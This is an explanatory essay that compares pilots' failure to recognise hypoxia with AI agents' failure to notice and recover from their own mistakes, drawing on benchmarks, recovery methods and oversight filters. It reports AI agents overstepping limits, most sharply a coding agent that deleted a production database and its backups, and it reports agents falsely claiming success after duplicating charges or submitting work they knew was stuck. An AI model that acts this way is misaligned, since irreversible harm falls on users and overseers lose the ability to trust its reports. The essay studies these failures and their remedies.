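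Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, endangers pilots when an aircraft loses cabin pressure or an oxygen system fails. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* (Shaw, Cabre and Gant, 2021) lists its effects between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, including confusion, poor judgment, fixation on the current task, reduced willpower and clumsy movements. Hypoxia can therefore interfere with all four steps. It can also cause euphoria, which makes the situation feel less urgent.

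In one experiment, more than 20 percent of participants did not carry out the emergency procedure while they were hypoxic, and another 17 percent carried it out when they were not. Feeling normal was therefore poor evidence that a participant was not hypoxic, and participants who felt hypoxic were sometimes wrong too.

The *time of useful consciousness* is how long a person can still perform tasks safely and effectively. It shrinks quickly with altitude:

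| Altitude | Usual estimate | After a sudden loss of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 feet | 3–5 minutes | 1.5–2.5 minutes |
| 30,000 feet | 1–2 minutes | 30–60 seconds |
| 35,000 feet | 30–60 seconds | 0–15 seconds |

These estimates may be too generous. Researchers often measured them with simple tasks such as sorting cards, and pilots usually recognise hypoxia only after their blood oxygen has dropped.

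AOPA, an American pilots' association, published a first-hand account of an altitude session in which the writer's blood-oxygen level fell to 80 percent. The writer noticed tingling fingers and ringing ears, thought it wise to take some oxygen, and told a companion that the mask was about to go on. That is the writer's last memory before passing out, and the companion had to put the mask on. The writer had recognized the problem and chosen the right action, but left it a few seconds too late.

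An experiment published in 1961 tested the last step almost by itself. In *Aircrew Oxygen Requirements in High Altitude Transport Aircraft*, Bryan, Leach and Stubbs put 108 people in a pressure chamber and took them from a simulated 8,000 feet to a much higher altitude in 15 seconds. Five seconds later, a bell rang and a light came on. The participants then had to put on a mask, set the oxygen supply, close four throttles and four switches, and correct a flight instrument. They had practised until they could do this quickly and without mistakes.

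All 101 people taken to 35,000 feet completed the procedure. At 40,000 feet, one of seven passed out after putting on his mask but before closing the throttles. He regained consciousness ten seconds later and immediately went back to steering. He took another 45 seconds to realise he had skipped the throttles and switches. In a similar earlier study by the same group, three of 26 people lost consciousness.

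The participants did not have to notice the problem, judge it or choose a response, because the bell signalled when to act and they had drilled what to do. They were also alert and knew what was about to happen. The result therefore shows that people can carry out a practised response in the first seconds of severe hypoxia, but not that they would have started it without the bell. Bryan and colleagues built in the delay because pilots tend to deal with the aircraft first, and by the time they realise something is wrong with themselves, it is almost too late.

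### Two weeks of short nights

Hypoxia can disable a person in seconds, while lack of sleep does its damage over days, which leaves more time to notice it. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights. In a separate experiment, other participants went three nights without sleep. The two experiments had 48 participants in total, aged 21 to 38.

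In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance kept getting worse on every mental task. By the end, the deficits matched those after as much as two nights without sleep. But reported sleepiness rose at first and then only slightly, and it did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. If participants slept for all of their time in bed, the group allowed four hours in bed exceeded this limit by 4.16 hours a day, or 58 hours over two weeks, and the group allowed six hours exceeded it by 2.16 hours a day, or 30 hours. The four-hour group had nearly twice as much excess time awake as the six-hour group, but the two groups reported feeling about equally tired.

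Self-reports were still useful at first. In an earlier sleep-restriction experiment, reported sleepiness tended to change a day before performance did. A tired person may therefore notice the start of the problem but not how far it has gone. These experiments tested only whether participants noticed the problem, because nobody asked them to decide whether they were still fit to work.

### Correct reasoning, wrong button

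Language models, like people short of oxygen or sleep, can describe the right action and then take another. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a game in which a model has several buttons and 50 turns to collect as much reward as possible. Each button gives a random reward with its own average. The model has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many turns on bad ones.

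A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. One common version of the score is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons about which little is known. Suppose that after ten turns, green has paid 0.5 on average over seven presses, blue has paid 0.3 over three, and nobody has pressed red. Green scores about 1.31 and blue about 1.54. Red has an unlimited bonus because n is zero, so the method chooses red.

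The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 percent of its calculations. Among those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent, it made what the paper calls the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 percent.)

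By these definitions, the greedy choice and the right one differ only while some button is still untried. Most of the measured gap therefore came from the model failing to try something new even when its own calculation favored it, and a stuck agent has to try something new to get out.

The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, tended instead to repeat the most frequent action in its history. When the researchers filled that history with repetitions of one action, the model chose it up to 96 percent of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model did so only 14 percent of the time. A small model may therefore continue a loop partly because the loop is already in its history, while a larger one is more likely to stay with the best action it has tried.

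*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers another explanation for the knowing-doing gap. Some good strategies require random choices, and language models are bad at making them even when they can state the right probabilities. This may explain failures in games where a player has to be unpredictable. It does not explain Gemma's result well, because UCB picks the option with the highest score.

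### Whether newer models still have the gap

Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, seem to have a smaller gap between judgment and action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all required an outside tool, and compared whether a model judged that it needed the tool with whether it used one. It took the share of cases in which the model recognized the need but didn't use a tool, and subtracted the share in which it used a tool without recognizing the need. The difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3 235B and 1.96 for its reasoning version. The two kinds of mismatch can cancel out, so the second figure does not prove that the reasoning version always acted on its judgment.

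Training can help too, but a gap between knowing and acting remains in small models. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a three-button version of the button game to test a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read scientific papers. When its reasoning was correct, the trained model took the correct action 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent for the model it was built on. However, its reasoning was correct in only 16.5 percent of steps, so incorrect reasoning was a much bigger problem than failure to act on correct reasoning.

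The knowledge a model fails to use may never appear in its text. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model could answer a question without a tool. Models used a tool unnecessarily, or failed to use one they needed, in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic cases and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions. In most of these cases, the probe found correct information about the model's limits, but the model did not act on it. However, a probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's choice, so "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what it finds.

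Two other tests measured abilities that matter for getting unstuck: carrying out a plan and holding back from acting. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave web-browsing agents plans written by people, so the agents did not have to choose what to do. They completed only 38.5 percent of the plans, and 34 percent of their actions changed nothing on the page. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether 17 leading models could both act when they should and hold back when they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back, and they were no more careful with actions that changed something.

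These figures do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. A low score on a long task also may not show which step failed. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agent with a reference program that has the same information and the same gaps. It separately measures how long the agent takes to state the correct diagnosis and how often it acts on that diagnosis.

### The self-correction blind spot

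An agent that notices a mistake must also treat it as something to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this depends on who seems to have made the mistake. Tsui put the same error, such as answering "what is 1 + 1?" with "the answer is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In both cases, the model had the chance to correct the error as it continued writing.

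If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it evidently has the knowledge. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (share corrected in its own text / share corrected in the user's text).

The study tested models on three sets of questions, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. One model reached the right answer in 55.6 percent of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 36.3 percent when the error was in its own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.363 / 0.556, or about 35 percent. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5 percent.

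Tsui attributes this mainly to training on polished answers, which rarely show someone making a mistake and then fixing it. In most of the ordinary training collections he examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. The table shows the share of errors in a model's own text that it then corrected.

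| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Its reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

The model had the relevant knowledge and often needed only the word "Wait" to use it. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the experiment does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

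Tsui also looked for a cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He measured how their internal activity differed, on average, when an error was in the model's own text rather than the user's. When he shifted the activity towards the pattern for user errors, the models generally corrected more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size mostly had little effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work in another way.

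The 64.5 percent figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted. When he showed models mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but as if the user had written them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The models could have corrected the mistakes they caught, but they may not have known that the rest were wrong.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent, so the problem was not confined to small open models. Most companies do not let outsiders write the start of a model's answer, so the test is hard to repeat on newer systems.

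### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

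If a model made errors at a constant rate, the number of steps before its chance of a flawless run fell to one half would be

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

where p is the chance of getting one step right. At 99 percent accuracy, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is about 693. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the growing record was harder to use because of its length, or the mistakes in it caused further mistakes.

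To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100 so that the history was always the same length. Even when the history had no errors, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

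Larger models were much less affected by length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

A made-up example shows why this can resemble a sustaining effect. Suppose a model makes errors 1 percent of the time with a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in its history adds 0.9 points to that rate. The error rate e settles at 10 percent, the solution to e = 1 + 0.9e. If each point added only 0.5, the rate would settle at 2 percent. As in a retry storm, the strength of the feedback matters more than the first mistake.

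Self-conditioning disappeared in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards the right result may also have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in ordinary models on more realistic tasks as well, including household chores and online shopping.

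But ignoring the past works in this task only because each step is simple. On a long task, even a reasoning model has to use its earlier conclusions, and some may be wrong, as the vending machine agents' belief about a delivery was.

### Evidence that models can detect their own states

A model can learn about its condition by reading its own record, but so can an outsider. The model would have an advantage if it could also detect something about its internal activity. Anthropic's introspection experiments, first released in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), tested this by changing that activity directly. The researchers added a pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

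Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection and named the concept, and some other models did so less often. In the published example, Claude reported the injection immediately, before its own answer could have given it a clue. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which, according to the paper, may be an embellishment prompted by the question. A model can therefore be right that something is unusual and still invent the details.

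Without control trials, a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials contain no injection, and scores detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. If a model answered yes in 30 percent of injected trials and 28 percent of controls, its answers would be nearly useless. If the rate in controls were 1 percent instead, a yes would be strong evidence of an injection, although the model would still miss most of them.

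These experiments end with a report, so they do not test whether the model then behaves differently. The study of tool use suggests it may not, because models often failed to act on information present in their internal activity. Tsui's experiment shows that changing internal activity can change behaviour, but the researcher, not the model, made the change.

An injected concept is also an unusually strong and sudden signal. A plan that went wrong 40 steps ago may leave nothing similar to detect. The evidence supports some limited and unreliable access to internal states, but there is little reason yet to rely on it to stop a failing agent.

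### Rules fixed in advance

Aviation deals with unreliable judgment by deciding how to respond before the flight. Code7700, a website for professional pilots, quotes American guidance that tells crew members to put on a mask and breathe pure oxygen immediately "if hypoxia is suspected". A confused pilot therefore does not have to work out whether the danger is real before acting.

*Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator* describes how Finnish Air Force pilots practise this. They fly a simulated mission until they recognise symptoms or a warning light comes on. Then they follow four steps:

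1. Turn on the emergency oxygen.
2. Close the main oxygen valve.
3. Descend with the nose 20 degrees down.
4. Set the radio transponder to the emergency code, 7700.

Other rules require a check at a set point, whether or not anything feels wrong. In a review of accidents in which hypoxia came on slowly, Code7700 argues that stricter preflight rules and a few timed checks of cabin pressure would have prevented all of them. That is easier to say in hindsight, but a timed check does avoid the main weakness of self-recognition, because pilots do the check even when they feel well.

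If an AI agent's rule is an instruction in its text, the model still has to notice that the rule applies and obey it. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers did not completely remove self-conditioning. The surrounding software can instead enforce a rule, such as the 50-step limit in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), whatever the model writes.

Schmied and colleagues tried seven ways of encouraging models to explore in the button game, and the most effective was again a fixed rule, which had the models press every button once at the start. Gemma 2 27B then performed nearly as well as UCB, because it usually chose well once it had some information about every option.

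The usual objection is that such rules fail in situations their designers did not expect. Following a rule to press every button takes 10 percent of the game when there are five buttons, 40 percent when there are twenty, and all of it when there are fifty. If one button deletes a database, the rule is dangerous from the start.

As with warnings, the response should depend on how much harm it would do if it were unnecessary. A pilot who puts on an oxygen mask unnecessarily loses very little, but an unnecessary emergency descent disrupts the flight and could bring the aircraft into other traffic. Likewise, a fixed rule for an AI agent can pause the agent first and let someone else decide whether to end the task.

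### A monitor outside the impaired state

*Estimation of Redox Status in Military Pilots during Hypoxic Flight-Simulation Conditions* describes altitude training in which pilots take off their masks at a simulated 25,000 feet and wait for symptoms. A doctor puts the mask back on anyone who loses their senses. The doctor needs enough oxygen to do this, but does not need to be more intelligent than the pilots.

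In a real cockpit, everyone may be short of oxygen at once, so Shaw and colleagues suggest wearable sensors that could warn the crew earlier. Military aircraft rarely use them yet, partly because movement, sweat and strong acceleration interfere with the readings. Fingertip sensors also become less accurate when blood oxygen falls below 70 to 80 percent. Even if the sensors give a warning, the pilot still needs to respond to it.

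A second AI model can serve a similar purpose. Tsui suggests passing one agent's work to another, which would then see the first agent's errors as coming from outside. This should help with mistakes that the first model could have corrected but did not, though it would help less if both models lacked the same knowledge. In Tsui's test of naturally occurring mistakes, models still missed at least 89 percent when the mistakes appeared to be someone else's. A useful monitor therefore needs to be separate from the agent and also have different information, such as a test result or a direct check of the stock.

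### A fresh record and practice at recovering

A person remains impaired for a while after the cause is gone. Shaw and colleagues report an experiment in which blood oxygen returned to normal within about a minute, but reactions were still slow during the ten minutes of recovery that followed. In another experiment, reactions were slower for up to 24 hours after half an hour at a simulated 18,000 feet.

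A language model can recover faster in one respect, because it retains nothing of its earlier mistakes once the software removes the record of a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as "memory-less functions". Sinha and colleagues found that removing old history reduced self-conditioning in models without special reasoning training. Removing history is easy with the running total, because one number contains everything the next step needs. Most tasks have no such summary, and one written by the failing agent may preserve the mistake that caused the trouble.

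Training can teach a model to recover. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included mistakes and corrections. This shrank the model's blind spot by 76.0 percent. On multi-step school mathematics, the blind spot fell from 97 to 35 percent. Over 98 percent of the examples were not mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction. Schmied and colleagues rewarded small models for good results in the button game. The smallest model then tried 12 percent more of the buttons, though it still explored less than it should have. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent.

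Training can help pilots use their time of useful consciousness better, but it cannot extend it. In one study that Shaw and colleagues cite, 64 percent of participants recognised hypoxia sooner at a later training session. The study had no control group, and the participants had gained more than two years of flying experience between sessions.

### When self-recognition helps

Recognising one's own symptoms can work if it happens early and leads straight to a practised action. *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* found no measurable loss of accuracy on two mental tests while participants breathed air equivalent to that at 20,300 feet. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and people can stay accurate while reacting more slowly. Still, the result suggests that some people have time to notice symptoms while they can think well enough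 to act on them.

*Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* cites a US Air Force analysis of aircrew who became hypoxic in flight. Of the 606 with altitude-chamber training, 3.8 percent lost consciousness, compared with 94 percent of the 50 without it. Training probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Untrained people with mild hypoxia may never have recognised or reported it, which would leave mostly severe cases in the untrained group.

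Nearly a quarter of the aircrew in that analysis detected their hypoxia because they remembered how it had felt in the chamber, as did two-thirds of respondents in the paper's own survey. Others found out only because they were inspecting the oxygen system, as they had been trained to do on every flight.

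## Should a stuck AI agent resume, start again or ask for help?

Once an agent, or the software around it, has noticed that a task is going wrong, it has to decide how much of the work to keep. There are five main options:

| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the failed step | All the work and the current plan | Nothing | The step fails again, or takes effect twice |
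| Replan from the current state | Files and record | The current plan | The new plan rests on the same mistaken belief |
| Roll back | Work up to a checkpoint | Everything after it | The checkpoint already contains the mistake |
| Restart | The original instructions | All progress | The agent repeats hours of work and meets the same obstacle |
| Escalate | All the work, if the agent pauses | Time | Nobody answers, or the question was unnecessary |

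An agent can combine these, for example by rolling back and then replanning. None of them undoes what the agent has already done outside its workspace.

### The newest saved state and the newest usable one

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a document. The agent saves an approved version as checkpoint A and later saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. Then a tool call fails.

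The agent should normally go back to A, the newest state fit for reuse. Restarting would repeat the approved work in A, and restoring B, the newest checkpoint, would bring back a state that has failed its check.

A checkpoint can stop being fit for reuse. A's approval may have expired by the time the tool call fails, or it may depend on facts that have since changed. The next action also has to be acceptable. If the failed call might already have changed something outside the document, repeating it could make the same change twice, even from a good checkpoint. The agent then has to find out what happened, or stop and ask.

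An agent that restores B may still repair it and produce a document that passes the check. Anyone who looks only at the final document will then conclude that the recovery worked, but the check may not cover every error in B. Suppose B lost a required citation and also changed a number in a table. If the check covers only the citation, a repair that puts the citation back will pass with the wrong number still in the table.

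Zhang and Liu compared a program that always restores the newest checkpoint with one that restores the newest approved checkpoint. In four scripted tasks where the two checkpoints differed, the second program chose the right one every time and the first never did. The same was true for 20 documents edited by a language model and restored as real files. Both programs ended with a valid result in every case, so the difference could not be seen from the final results.

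In another set of runs, when a task failed at its eighth step, an agent that started again needed eight extra actions, while one that restored the previous step's checkpoint needed one. The last set tested whether a controller would also refuse to continue when all the approvals had expired or when an unresolved outside effect ruled out every way of continuing. The controller decided correctly in all 36 runs.

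These perfect scores show that the programs followed rules the researchers had given them, without having to judge for themselves whether a checkpoint deserved trust. Zhang and Liu chose the 20 documents because each had failed the check, so the experiment does not show how often agents face this choice. They also did not measure the resources the extra checks used or compare their method with asking a person.

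### How far back to go

An approved checkpoint may still come after the mistake that caused the failure. If the agent made its mistake at step 5, and the check at step 8 did not cover that decision, returning to step 8 preserves the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that chooses the restore point in two stages. A language model first selects a range of checkpoints that ends before the decision that led to the failure, then picks one from that range, excluding known dead ends. The model's input also includes how often the agent has returned to each checkpoint, which should help keep the agent from rolling back in a loop.

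After a rollback, an agent with no memory of the failure will probably make the same decision again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore keeps separate notes on earlier attempts, though these may preserve a wrong explanation of the failure. It restores the agent's record and its environment to the same moment, because restoring only the files would leave the agent with a record of edits that no longer exist.

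### Effects that rollback cannot undo

Suppose an agent sends an email, fails at a later step and returns to a checkpoint saved before the email. The recipient still has the message, but the agent's restored record shows it as unsent, so the agent may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a restored agent tends to write a slightly different request, which the receiving service treats as new. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer a way to roll back.

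Even without a rollback, an agent may not know what it has done. An error message does not prove that nothing happened, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains. Checking before trying again is sensible, but it can fail as follows:

1. The agent asks a billing service to charge a customer and gets no reply before the timeout.
2. It looks at the list of charges and finds nothing.
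3. It sends the charge again, and this one goes through.
4. The first request, which was only slow, now arrives. The customer has paid twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with nine recent models, using six simulated services. The table gives results for the six strongest models, which were instructed to do everything exactly once.

| What happened to the first request | Episodes with a duplicate |
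|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and reported success | 74% |

Better models help in the first two rows, where a careful check reveals the truth, but much less in the others. In the third row, the agent cannot tell a request that is still in transit from one that got lost, so Li could prove that no amount of checking is safe without a known limit on the delay. In the last row, the agent has no sign that there is anything to check. Agents also reported success in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

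Waiting longer works if the delay is short and predictable. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before checking raised the share of tasks done exactly once from 39 to 99 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84 percent of tasks were done exactly once, even with a one-hour wait.

A more reliable remedy is to make the operation safe to repeat, which engineers call *idempotent*. Setting a thermostat to 20 °C is idempotent, but raising it by one degree is not. An agent can make a payment idempotent by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key. The service makes the payment only once per key and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining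 duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or created a new key for the retry.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's program had failed halfway, after some of its actions had taken effect in simulated apps. In about a quarter of these cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end. Of 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated something, four deleted the user's data, for instance by emptying a shopping cart that had been full before the task began, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Most of the models studied were old or small.

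In a pilot with 17 of these runs, keys supplied by the model did not noticeably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its program. This failure, which Li also saw occasionally in stronger models, suggests that the surrounding software should assign the keys. But a key cannot stop the agent from placing a wrong order the first time.

Designers can also pair an action with a *compensating action* that counteracts it, such as a refund for a charge. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the saga, a 1987 database technique. In a saga, a long job consists of small steps, each with its own compensating action, and if the job fails, the system runs these in reverse order. But a refund can fail, and even if it succeeds, the customer may already have overdrawn an account. Some actions have no real counterpart, such as sending a message that someone has since read.

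The remaining option is for the agent to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. Asking people to approve every action works badly because they stop reading the requests, but irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they make up 0.8 percent of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would stop about once in 125 actions. A model judged each action separately, so the estimate could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

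Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar filter in the coding tool Cursor. A small model reviews actions that existing rules do not cover and blocks about 4 percent of them. The agent gets the reason for the block and can look for a safer way, so users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of conversations. The company does not report how many harmful actions the reviewer let through.

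### A deleted database

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how a coding agent destroyed two and a half years of course data on February 26, 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a *state file* listing the resources it manages.

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed and began to build everything again.
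2. He noticed the long list of new equipment, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
4. The agent then decided that it would be "cleaner and simpler" to have Terraform delete everything in its state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

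The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Grigorev paid for faster support from AWS, whose staff found a backup that he could not see in his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

The old state file correctly recorded the platform and was useful for comparing equipment, but using it as a list of things to delete was disastrous. This is why Zhang and Liu want systems to approve a saved state and an action together. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

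He has since put backups outside Terraform's control, turned on deletion protection, and set up a daily test that restores the latest backup and reads from it. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands.

Providers can also make deletion less final. After an agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS, its cloud provider, Railway, extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. Tom's Hardware reports that these used to take effect immediately, while customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made on Railway's website.

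### Do agents ask at the right time?

An agent can fail to ask for help when it needs information, or ask when it doesn't. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or made vague three to five necessary facts in each task, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, and most of the gaps became visible only after it had started work.

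The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, along with both kinds of error.

| Model and task | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps missed | Questions that were off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |
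| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 65% | 74% |

GPT-5.4 mostly failed to notice that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often but did not always act on what it noticed (the knowing-doing gap). In 45 percent of its failures in one category, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

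Trinh and colleagues combine the two errors in a score called Ask-F1,

2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P is the share of questions that were on target and R is the share of gaps that the agent resolved. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has P = 0.08 and R = 0.80, and scores only 0.145. Asking about everything is therefore a poor way to do well.

Agents look worse when judged by their success rates than by their questions, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80 percent chance of resolving each gap would resolve all of them in only 41 percent of tasks with four gaps (0.8⁴). The simulated colleague also rejects any question that is not about a planted gap, even a reasonable one. A real colleague might have noticed that the agent was heading in the wrong direction.

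Models ask more questions than they used to. On the part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) that tests clarifying questions, twelve older assistants scored below 10 percent, while four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 percent. But models don't always ask the right amount. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked anything, and Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent of theirs.

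Instructions alone do not seem to fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when necessary either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Training works better. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that did not. On these numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of addressing a gap. A further reward for the share of gaps found pushed the model towards asking more. The trained model improved on both kinds of error, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

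These tests used models from early 2026 or before. Li's tests on simulated services included newer models, with partly reassuring results. When the agents could not check whether an action had taken effect, the strongest models turned to a human operator in 87 percent of episodes in which a fault had taken effect. They also produced fewer duplicates (13 percent) than when they could check (28 to 31 percent). Being able to check made them overconfident, because they trusted a list that was not yet up to date.

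### Pauses and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's study covers about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. The more experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and interrupting it.

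On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why the agent paused | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
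| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Many interruptions in the largest group may mark points where the agent should have asked a question, but not every interruption does. In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a project's README file and the agent began to install software instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The request was clear the first time, so a question would only have wasted time.

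Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Counts of pauses cannot show whether it does, because nobody knows what would have happened if the agent had continued. Finding out would require tasks with known gaps, as in HiL-Bench, or a sample of pauses that users had rated as useful or not.

### Asking with a fixed error rate

Robotics researchers worked on this question before today's agents existed. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Some of the robot failure detectors described earlier use the same method to set their alarm thresholds.

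Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot needs to know how low a probability it can safely ignore, and it learns this from examples in which people have marked the right action:

1. The researchers collect, say, 19 such examples and note the probability that the model gave to the right action in each.
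2. They choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10 percent. With 19 examples, the threshold is then the second-lowest of those probabilities. Suppose it is 0.22.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.22.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot does it. Otherwise, it asks.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both actions remain and the robot asks for help. If it assigns 0.90 to the plastic bowl, only that action remains. On average, the remaining actions will include the right one at least 90 percent of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. With a poor model, the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often.

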